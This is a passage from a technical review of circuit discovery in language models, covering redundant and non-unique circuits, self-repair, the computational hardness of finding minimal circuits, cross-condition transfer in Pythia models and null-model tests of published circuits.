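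Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore ran each search with both noising and denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. In the indirect object circuit, nearly all OR gates joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, as one would expect of backups. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

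Searching in both directions also made the results more repeatable. For circuits of 1,000 edges on this task, two runs differed on average by about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and about 90 fewer with trained switches. Redundant paths therefore explain some of the variation between runs, though 22 edges is a small share of 1,000. The labels are approximate, because an ADDER edge can be mislabeled as an AND or OR edge if one search returns a larger circuit than the other.

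The order of ACDC's tests also affects the resulting circuit in practice. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. On the indirect object task with corrupted values, the circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in all of them. With zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 appeared in all of them.

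### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known sign of redundancy in language models is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. In the indirect object task, ablating all the name movers barely reduced GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. But self-repair does not always mean that the model has a second path to the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the recovery to two heads that normally lower the right name's score and did so less after the ablation. Only the true backup heads are an alternative route, because they do not lower the right name's score in the intact model and begin to raise it once the name movers are ablated.

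*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair across several model families and sizes when single heads were ablated on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. One contributor was the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model produces its output. Removing a head's output changes the scale of everything else, which can offset some of the loss even if the model has no spare circuit.

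A toy model from *The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows why an ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret. One component passes on its input u as x, and a later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f. If f is always −x, the output is always 0. If f is 0 while x is intact and u when x is missing, the output is always u. Setting x to zero makes no difference in either case, even though x produces the output in the second case before the ablation and never influences it in the first. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to compare what the later component does before and after the ablation.

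### Listing every explanation of a small network

Showing that a behaviour has several circuits is easiest in a network small enough for researchers to check every candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, does this for a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers proceeded as follows:

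1. They listed all the possible circuits and ran each one as if it were a separate network. 85 circuits made no errors.
2. They tried to interpret each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. Working layer by layer, they looked for gates that were consistent with each neuron's activations. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.
3. They then worked in the opposite direction. They wrote down two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the formulas' intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing an intermediate value had the same effect in the formula and the network. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each formula.

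A single circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because a neuron's activation can take many values, while a logic gate's output is either on or off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the analyst counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Each such choice multiplies the number of interpretations.

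The figure of 85 exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because a perfect circuit with a harmless extra edge counts as another perfect circuit. The conflict between the two formulas is more serious, since they describe different computations and both passed the causal test. More data could not resolve it. Apart from a little random noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and the researchers had tested them all, so the explanation is not identifiable by these criteria.

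Méloux, Maniu and colleagues then trained networks on various logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers. As the width rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for the formula-first method rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits containing 70 percent or more of the network.

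By contrast, when one network with a fixed width of three was trained on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. The researchers had expected a network trained on more gates to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving fewer spare for alternative circuits.

Large language models are very wide, which alone would suggest that they have astronomical numbers of equivalent circuits. But they also use the same weights for a huge range of tasks, which could remove many of those circuits, so extrapolating from single-task toy networks is unsafe. The result doesn't show that large models have unique circuits either, since the decline levelled off after four tasks.

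*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also uses small networks and Boolean tasks, and reports more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Simpler tasks also gave more redundant circuits, although these tended to lie along a single causal pathway. Some of the many circuits found in toy networks may therefore be variations on one pathway.

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which are three neurons wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network cannot have exactly one valid circuit. But the part they searched was as small as the toy networks, so this is weak evidence about large layers.

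### Every subset of twelve neurons

No one can list all the circuits in a language model, but it is easy to list all the subsets of a small group of neurons. Ömer Tekin Yavuz did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026). The study responded to a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made the model Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz instead selected new groups of 12 neurons in four smaller models and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group.

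The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed his father. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons at the last token with their values from a simpler question, in this example "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if "Simba" then had a higher logit than "Scar".

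| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with non-overlapping flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

In 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model initially favored the right answer only weakly. It happened in 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit initially led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing results from one of the models, and so calls this link exploratory.

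The link could arise because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into three separate sets that each flip it. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The real effects were close to additive (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), so non-overlapping subsets may be parts of one effect spread across many neurons rather than separate mechanisms.

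In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 percent. For 8 of 10 questions, non-overlapping subsets of these neurons could each produce at least half of that effect. But replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for all these questions, so the subsets were not alternative stores of knowledge about individual capitals.

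### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for alternative whole circuits. They found one circuit for the indirect object task by training on/off switches for the edges, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.04. (Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.) With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. On eight other tasks, the index for each pair of circuits was between 0.05 and 0.11.

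They then ran the search 20 times on the indirect object task. The circuits averaged 929 edges each and together included 7,382 distinct edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Even without the penalty, the circuits found from 20 different random starts shared only 20 edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task has no single privileged circuit and that the alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active in the intact model.

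The paper's own results suggest a more modest conclusion, that the 20 circuits may be a small common core plus hundreds of edges that contribute much less. With only the 11 shared edges, the model still chose the right name more than 90 percent of the time. The two nearly disjoint circuits also do not behave like independent routes. Removing the first from the full model reduced accuracy to 46 percent, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 edges they share are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

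Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem about pairs of edge sets that overlap little and make nearly the same total contribution to the output. If the model's preferred answer leads by a wide enough margin, both sets give that answer. They argue that such pairs must exist because there are so many possible sets, but the theorem itself only assumes that one does. It also assumes that the edges' effects are roughly linear, which is doubtful when an analyst removes more than 95 percent of the model's edges. A large margin makes it easier for many different circuits to preserve an answer, but it has the opposite effect in Yavuz's experiment, where it makes the answer harder for many small groups of neurons to flip.

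Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different-looking circuits in Pythia models carry out the same computation. They also cite a study of Llama-2 7B that found several paths writing the answer at the same time, so redundancy also occurs outside toy networks and GPT-2.

### The difficulty of finding a best circuit

If many circuits are good enough, an analyst could look for the best one, usually the smallest that reproduces the behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a faithful circuit below a given size is NP-hard in networks made of MLP layers, with single neurons as nodes, even if the circuit only has to work on one input. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The problem is harder still if the circuit must work on all possible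 inputs, and it remains hard in shallow networks.

Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Counting the faithful circuits is also intractable, so an analyst has no efficient general way to learn how many alternatives a search has missed. It is also intractable to find a small set of neurons that overlaps with every faithful circuit, which would be one way to define a necessary core.

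Adolfi and colleagues found that a more modest goal, identifying a quasi-minimal circuit, is feasible. Such a circuit is faithful and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, but it may also contain any number of unnecessary neurons. One can find it by removing neurons from the full network one at a time until the behaviour fails, then putting the last one back. They argue that ACDC is well suited to finding these circuits, which could explain why its results are often useful but neither minimal nor consistent.

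Checking for redundancy is also practical in a small group of neurons. Testing whether a behaviour survives the removal of each possible subset of 12 neurons takes 4,096 runs, as in Yavuz's study, but the same test on 30 neurons would take over a billion.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The results also don't establish whether the smallest circuit is unique. But they imply that even if it is unique, two reasonable searches can disagree because neither has found it.

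### Should the sparsest circuit win?

Preferring the sparsest circuit doesn't always settle the choice between equally faithful ones. The preference is natural, because simpler explanations are easier to understand and a smaller circuit has less room for irrelevant parts. But sparsity can't distinguish between circuits of the same size, such as the 1,024 in the example with ten redundant pairs. It also did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, who question whether an analyst should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

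The sparsest circuit also depends on the test it must pass. Chen, Yang and colleagues proved that, in their framework, the smallest fully faithful circuit includes every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate, whereas the smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage to the behaviour includes only one edge of each AND gate but every edge of each OR gate. Ablating the sparsest faithful circuit could therefore fail to disable a behaviour, because the omitted OR edges would sustain it.

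Chen, Jin and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest set that still worked. They found a circuit of just three edges that chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. The evidence that these edges are essential is mixed. Removing them from the circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3 percent, and a search barred from using them found no circuit with an accuracy above 80 percent. But removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, and only removing two or more broke the behaviour. When the search handled the two possible orders of the names separately, it also found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges.

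The head in this circuit is one of the two that, according to *Copy Suppression*, normally lower the score of the right name. The circuit may work because it leaves out the head's query and key inputs, so the head's attention is spread evenly over the sentence. If the head lowers the score of every name it attends to, it lowers "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. The sparsest circuit would then find the right answer by counting names, using a head that works against that answer in the intact model.

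## Whether circuits that look different compute the same thing

When two accurate circuits share few edges, the model may have several separate ways of doing the task, or it may have only one and each search found a different part of it. In the second case, a realist can still say the behaviour has one mechanism, but has to accept that a list of edges doesn't identify it.

### What "the same" could mean

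Two circuits do the same thing in the weakest sense if they are equally accurate, but they can each answer 90 of 100 prompts correctly and still fail on different prompts. They match in a stronger sense if they give the same answer to every prompt, including the same wrong answers.

Circuits that give identical answers may still compute them differently. In the indirect object task, one circuit could output the name that occurs only once, and another the name that isn't the subject of the second clause. Both rules give the same name on every standard prompt. To tell them apart, an analyst has to add a sentence that repeats that name, which leaves the first rule without an answer, or intervene on a step that only one of the rules has.

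### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten distractor words, and then the first five words again. The model had to output the target, as an induction head would. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data, with about a 3.5-fold range in each band, and took all the words in a prompt from one band. A control condition mixed the bands, with common words appearing more often. All words were lower-case, and every band had the same mix of word lengths.

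They generated three datasets for each combination of five Pythia models and the five conditions, and ran ACDC on each dataset, which gave 75 circuits. They chose one threshold per model using only the control condition, so differences between bands could not come from different thresholds. The four larger models got at least 92.9 percent of answers right in every band, and their circuits kept at least 80 percent of that accuracy. Pythia-70M got only 30 to 67 percent right, which makes its results harder to interpret.

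| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Edges in all 15 circuits, as a share of the average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 65.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 37.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 24.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 24.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 15.4% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. The gap was statistically reliable in every model but never exceeded 0.032. In the largest model, even two circuits from the same band had an overlap index of only 0.385, so word frequency explains little of the difference between circuits.

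The last column shows what Bayat Makou and colleagues call the universal core. Its decline could mean that larger models develop separate circuits for rare and common words, but noisier searches would also shrink the core, even if the model used the same mechanism for every band. An edge is in the core only if all 15 searches keep it. If each search independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping an edge, the edge has only a 21 percent chance of being in the core.

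Edges found in only one band were also unstable. Between 87 and 93 percent appeared in just one of the band's three circuits, and only 1 to 2 percent appeared in all three. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges with EAP-IG, most of these band-specific edges fell outside the top N, where N is the number of edges in the ACDC circuit. This suggests that many edges were marginal, and that small changes in the data affected which of them ACDC kept.

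### Keeping edges or whole components

A circuit's score also depends on what the analyst leaves intact. Suppose a model has components A, B and C, and each sends its result to every later component and to the output. This gives six edges. A search returns a circuit with two of them, A to B and B to the output.

In edge-level evaluation, the analyst keeps those two edges and corrupts the other four. In source-level evaluation, the analyst keeps every edge that leaves A or B, because A and B are each the source of an edge in the circuit. This leaves five of the six edges intact, including the direct edge from A to the output, which the search had rejected. Suppose the path through B supplies a signal of 1, the direct edge supplies 1.5, and the right answer requires at least 2. The circuit then fails the edge-level test but passes the source-level test.

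Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing the universal core both ways:

| Model | Accuracy of full circuits, edge-level | Accuracy of core, edge-level | Accuracy of core, source-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% |

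In Pythia-1.4B, source-level evaluation, which keeps all the edges that leave the core's components, raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. The core has 350 edges, but a component in this model has almost 200 outgoing edges on average, so source-level evaluation restores much of the network. In every model, the core scored higher at source level than the full circuits did at edge level.

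Source-level evaluation is reasonable for showing only that certain components matter, but it is misleading for claims about particular connections, because edges that the search left out may be responsible for the result. It also makes circuits look interchangeable too easily, since a circuit that lacks most of the edges it needs can still score close to 100 percent on any band.

### Testing circuits on other bands

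If a circuit from the low-frequency band were specialised for rare words, it should do worse on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the universal core, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in edge-level accuracy on each band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

A transfer efficiency near 100 percent means the added edges raise accuracy equally on all bands, and one near 0 means they raise it only on their own band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 percent. Pythia-70M had the lowest efficiency, at 81 percent. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most about 3 points.

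The transfer test seems to have added every edge outside the core, including many that most bands share, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one band. In all five models, the gain on the added edges' own band matches the whole difference between the core and the full circuits in the table above. In another test, edges found in only one band contributed almost none of this difference, while edges found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99 percent of it in the four larger models. If the transfer test did add all the edges outside the core, it shows that whole circuits work across bands but provides little evidence about the band-specific edges.

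Whole circuits transferred well in most cases. In the four larger models, a circuit's average accuracy on other conditions was 93 to 99 percent of its accuracy on its own condition. Transfer was weakest in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two bands of more common words scored 71.7 percent on the two bands of rarer words. The rarer bands' own circuits averaged about 83 percent there, about 11 points higher. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because circuits for rare words were somewhat larger and contained many of the edges in circuits for common words.

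The edges had a small advantage on their own band, 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in every model. The advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros instead of corrupted values, and they conclude that it probably came from the ablation method. But with zeros, circuits in the three largest models got almost every answer wrong, so there was little accuracy left to compare. With mean values, the advantage in those models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but varied too much to be statistically significant. A slight specialisation is still possible.

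### Swapping internal states

Transfer tests only compare accuracy, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also looked at internal states. They ran the full model on a prompt from one band, copied its residual stream at the last position into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94 percent of the time for every pair of bands. The success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

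This result is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from the layer where the swap worked best. In three of the five models, that was the last layer. The model computes its output from the last position's vector after that layer, so replacing the vector replaces the answer, however the model arrived at it. In the other two models, only two layers remained after the swap. The experiment shows that the models represent their answers in a similar format for rare and common words late in the computation, but it reveals little about how they found those answers.

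Bayat Makou and colleagues also found one clear internal difference when they read off the model's provisional prediction after each layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the prediction for the rarest of the four bands settled more than a quarter of the model's depth later than the prediction for the most common band. The same components may take more steps to process rare words, but the processing isn't identical in every respect.

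### Would the tests detect two mechanisms?

Finding no specialisation means little if the tests could not have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the last token in a table memorised during training.

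Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether each model used different parts for the two rules, and six did. In one of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers reduced accuracy on copying from 100 percent to 0 and left the memorised rule intact. Ablating the MLP blocks in those layers reduced accuracy on the memorised rule to 20 percent and left copying at 99 percent.

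The search and transfer tests then gave very different results from those for the frequency bands. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between rules was about −6 percent, so one rule's added edges did not help with the other. This shows that the method can detect a sharp division between mechanisms, but not that it would detect a partial one, such as between two mechanisms that share most of their components.

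Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated the main comparison on a grammar task, in which the model must choose "are" after "The curtains near the scaffold". They again found 75 circuits. In the three bands with matched word lengths, transfer efficiency was between 94 and 99 percent, and circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band in only one model, where it was 1.9 points. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, and in four of the five models, circuits for common words transferred better than those for rare words. The researchers did not repeat the internal swaps, so the evidence from this task is about accuracy.

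### Can Mahale's result also be true?

Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about circuits for the indirect object task, because agreement between the circuits on which prompts they got right was barely above chance (kappa = 0.015).

The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions do, because the Pythia circuits did not agree closely on individual prompts either. Any two circuits in the four larger models were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of prompts, but they were accurate enough to match that often by chance. If two circuits are each right 87.9 percent of the time, as the average Pythia-1.4B circuit was, and their errors are unrelated, they should match on

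0.879² + 0.121² = 0.787

or about 79 percent of prompts. The same calculation gives 93 percent for the average Pythia-410M circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands, and close to zero for circuits from the same band. Their evidence for equal accuracy is therefore strong, but their evidence for equal answers is weak.

Some of the low kappas may come from how the studies compared prompts. Circuits from the same Pythia band came from separate datasets with different test prompts. In Mahale's study, the evaluation prompts depended on the random seed, which differed in about four fifths of the circuit pairs. If the comparison matched prompts by their position in each sample, those pairs would show no agreement beyond chance even if the circuits were identical.

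The two studies also selected circuits differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and one kind of ablation, with thresholds chosen to give accurate circuits. Mahale pooled circuits from many settings, including tiny ones that performed close to chance. Pooling circuits from different methods could hide a common mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG and kept as many edges as ACDC had, the circuits in the four larger Pythia models were right only 2 to 15 percent of the time. Mixing these with the ACDC circuits would have made circuits from the same model look far from interchangeable.

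Differences in size don't fully explain Mahale's result, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, including the largest and most accurate ones. But the same-size circuits came from different ablations and metrics, and the comparison of prompts may still have been faulty.

Each study could also be right about its own task. A model needs only one method to copy a repeated sequence, but it could use different methods for different sentences in the indirect object task.

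### An experiment that could decide

Neither study compared accurate circuits from many different settings on the same prompts. An experiment that did so could go as follows:

1. The analyst searches for circuits with many combinations of settings, as Mahale did, and keeps only those that reach, say, 90 percent of the full model's accuracy in one fixed edge-level test. The analyst compares only circuits of similar size.
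2. The analyst runs all of them on one new set of prompts, with enough hard ones that errors are common, and compares their logit differences on each prompt as well as whether they were right.
3. The analyst changes an intermediate step, such as the signal for where the repeated name first occurred, and checks whether the circuits' answers change in the same way.
4. For comparison, the analyst applies the same tests to repeated searches with a single combination of settings, and to circuits from a model with two known mechanisms.

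If circuits from different settings agree about as well as circuits from repeated searches, Mahale's low kappa probably came from pooling weak circuits with strong ones or from mismatched prompts. If they differ as much as circuits for two known mechanisms differ from each other, the Pythia result does not extend to this task or to other search methods. The third step matters most because two circuits could give the same answers through different intermediate computations.

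### Families of prompts

There is some evidence that GPT-2 small uses different methods for different indirect object sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt using ACC++, which needs only one run of the model and no corrupted input.

An attention head computes how much to attend to a token by comparing that token's vector with the vector at the current position. Franco and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to split this comparison into pairs of directions. A candidate signal is whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions. Their method, ACC++, estimates how much each signal contributes to the head's attention and removes the strongest ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become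 edges in the circuit, and the method then repeats the process for the attention heads that sent them.

One study compared the circuits for different prompts and grouped similar ones. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second at the start of the sentence. In Pythia-160M, they formed more and smaller groups that followed the wording of the prompt, such as whether it began with "While" or "Then". Circuits for the same task can therefore group differently in different models.

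The two families in GPT-2 small used many of the same components and signals, but one of the name movers received very different signals in each. When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and this name mover attended to that mark. The cue was missing when the right name came first, and the name mover relied on more general signals about repeated sentence structure.

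Circuits can therefore share a component but compute different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues found different edges with little sign that the circuits functioned differently, whereas Franco and colleagues found the same head with different inputs. An ordinary circuit graph could miss a difference in inputs, because it shows that one head sends output to another but not which part of that output the second head uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for specialisation at this level.

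The multilingual model mGPT showed a similar pattern on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Components were largely the same across languages, but some signals differed. Circuits also differed more between more distantly related languages, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genealogical distance. Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive because there were only six pairs of languages.

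### When is a difference genuine?

The families in GPT-2 small are more likely to reflect a real difference than the Pythia frequency bands. They separate clearly, follow a property of the sentence, and use signals that make sense for that property. But a language model wrote and scored the descriptions of the signals, and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a meaningful description. ACC++ also explains only why heads attend where they do, which is part of how the model gets its answer.

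Franco and colleagues did not test whether one family's circuits work on the other family's prompts. Removing the "second item in a pair" signal from the full model would be a more specific test. If their account is right, this should make the answer worse when the correct name comes second and have little effect when it comes first.

Transfer tests can mislead whether a circuit passes or fails. A circuit may fail on other prompts because it is too small, as may have happened with the circuits for common words in Pythia-1.4B. It may pass because it contains two mechanisms, like the circuit that researchers found in Llama by mixing addition problems with questions about boxes. The most convincing evidence that two mechanisms differ is that ablating one set of parts disables only the first behaviour and ablating another set disables only the second. Six of the seven small transformers that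 Bayat Makou and colleagues trained passed this test. However, two computations can differ without using separate parts. The seventh transformer had learned both rules just as well but failed the test because its memorised rule also relied on attention heads.

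## Whether circuits differ from what chance would produce

A search that keeps the top k edges returns k edges from any model, even one that has learned nothing. The result is evidence of a mechanism only if it is better than chance would produce. Analysts check this with a null model, a randomised comparison that shows what the search would return if there were no mechanism. A badly chosen null model can make almost anything look significant, as network scientists found with modularity.

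### Modules in random graphs

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same probability p of having a link. Such a graph has no planted groups, so one might expect even its best division to have a modularity Q close to zero. A graph with S nodes has about S²p/2 links. If a division has r groups of equal size, with k links inside each, then

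Q = 2rk / (S²p) − 1/r

Take S = 200 and p = 0.02, which gives about 400 links. A random division into seven groups puts about 8 links inside each, so Q = 112/800 − 1/7, or roughly zero. But Guimerà and colleagues calculated that such a graph typically also has a division into seven groups with about 36 links inside each. That division scores 504/800 − 1/7 = 0.49. They also gave a simpler approximation for the best score,

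Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/pS)^(2/3)

which comes to 0.86 × 0.63 = 0.54 for this graph.

Any one division of a random graph is very unlikely to have so many internal links. But there are so many possible divisions that some do, and an algorithm that maximises Q searches for those. A random graph can therefore score as high as one built with real groups, so a Q of 0.5 is little evidence of real groups until it is compared with the scores of similar random graphs.

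Mathematicians have since corrected the details. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, review proofs that the best score in a large random graph with c links per node almost always lies between 0.668/√c and 3.06/√c. It therefore shrinks with the square root of c, more slowly than the 2004 formula implies. With four links per node, the lower bound is 0.33. (The upper bound is above 1, so it says nothing here.)

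McDiarmid and Skerman also warn against comparing the division an algorithm found with random divisions of the same graph, which is "likely to give a false positive". Random divisions score below zero on average in every graph, so almost any division found by search will score higher. A fair test applies an equally thorough search to random graphs and compares the best scores.

These proofs are about Q, but the same problem arises when searching for a circuit among many candidates. GPT-2 small's graph has 2^32,491 possible sets of edges, and a circuit search picks one because it scores well. Comparing that set with random sets is like comparing an optimised division with random ones.

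### Matching the null to the claim

Suppose a search returns 500 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. Three of them form a route that carries the right name to the output, and the other 497 do nothing. A random set of 500 edges has about a (500/32,491)³ chance of containing that route, or 4 in a million. If no other route works, the circuit will beat almost every random set, even though 99.4 percent of its edges are useless. The test shows that the circuit contains something useful, but not which of its edges are useful.

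Different null models suit different claims:

| Null model | What it keeps fixed | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | Number of edges | These edges matter more than an arbitrary set of the same size |
| Random parts of the same types | Number of heads and number of MLP blocks | These particular parts matter, whatever the circuit's mix of heads and MLP blocks |
| Rewired graphs | Each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges, and the order of the layers | The wiring has a pattern that a few busy nodes and the layer order do not explain |
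| The same search in a network with random weights | Architecture and search method | Training produced the structure that the search reports |

Mahale's size-matched baseline and the 100 random edge sets that Bayat Makou and colleagues used in Pythia belong to the first type, and Li and Subramani's capacity-matched control belongs to the second.

To rewire a graph, an analyst repeatedly picks two edges, such as A to C and B to D, and replaces them with A to D and B to C, so every node keeps its number of edges. For a transformer, the analyst must reject any swap that would send information from a later layer to an earlier one. Otherwise the comparison includes graphs that no transformer could have, and the real circuit may differ from them only because its edges point forwards.

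Only the last of the four null models in the table repeats the search. This makes it the closest equivalent to searching a random graph for its best division, and the only one that can show whether the search is flexible enough to find a convincing circuit anywhere.

### Tests on six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues made an early attempt to test circuits against explicit null models in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They examined six circuits. Two were in compiled transformers like the one Miller and colleagues studied. Two were in small trained transformers without MLP blocks: an induction circuit and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two were GPT-2 small's circuits for the indirect object task and for completing a span of years.

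Three of their tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The researchers allowed anything from 40 to 60 percent.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit has been ablated, the remaining model's score should no longer rise and fall with the full model's score from prompt to prompt.
- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times.

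| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Span of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The entry is "unclear" because the paper's main text lists the documentation circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differed significantly from the irrelevant ones.

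None of the circuits from trained models came close to equivalence with the full model. The indirect object circuit came closest, but it beat the full model on only 24 percent of prompts. The failures on minimality were also substantial, since the researchers could remove about 20 percent of the edges from the indirect object circuit, and about half from the span-of-years circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

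Passing the equivalence and independence tests is harder to interpret than failing them, because a circuit passes whenever the data do not show a problem, including when there are too few data to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real problems.

They also compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits built from complete paths between input and output, which are a harder comparison than scattered edges. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100, the number needed to show with statistical significance that it beats more than 90 percent of random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's edges.

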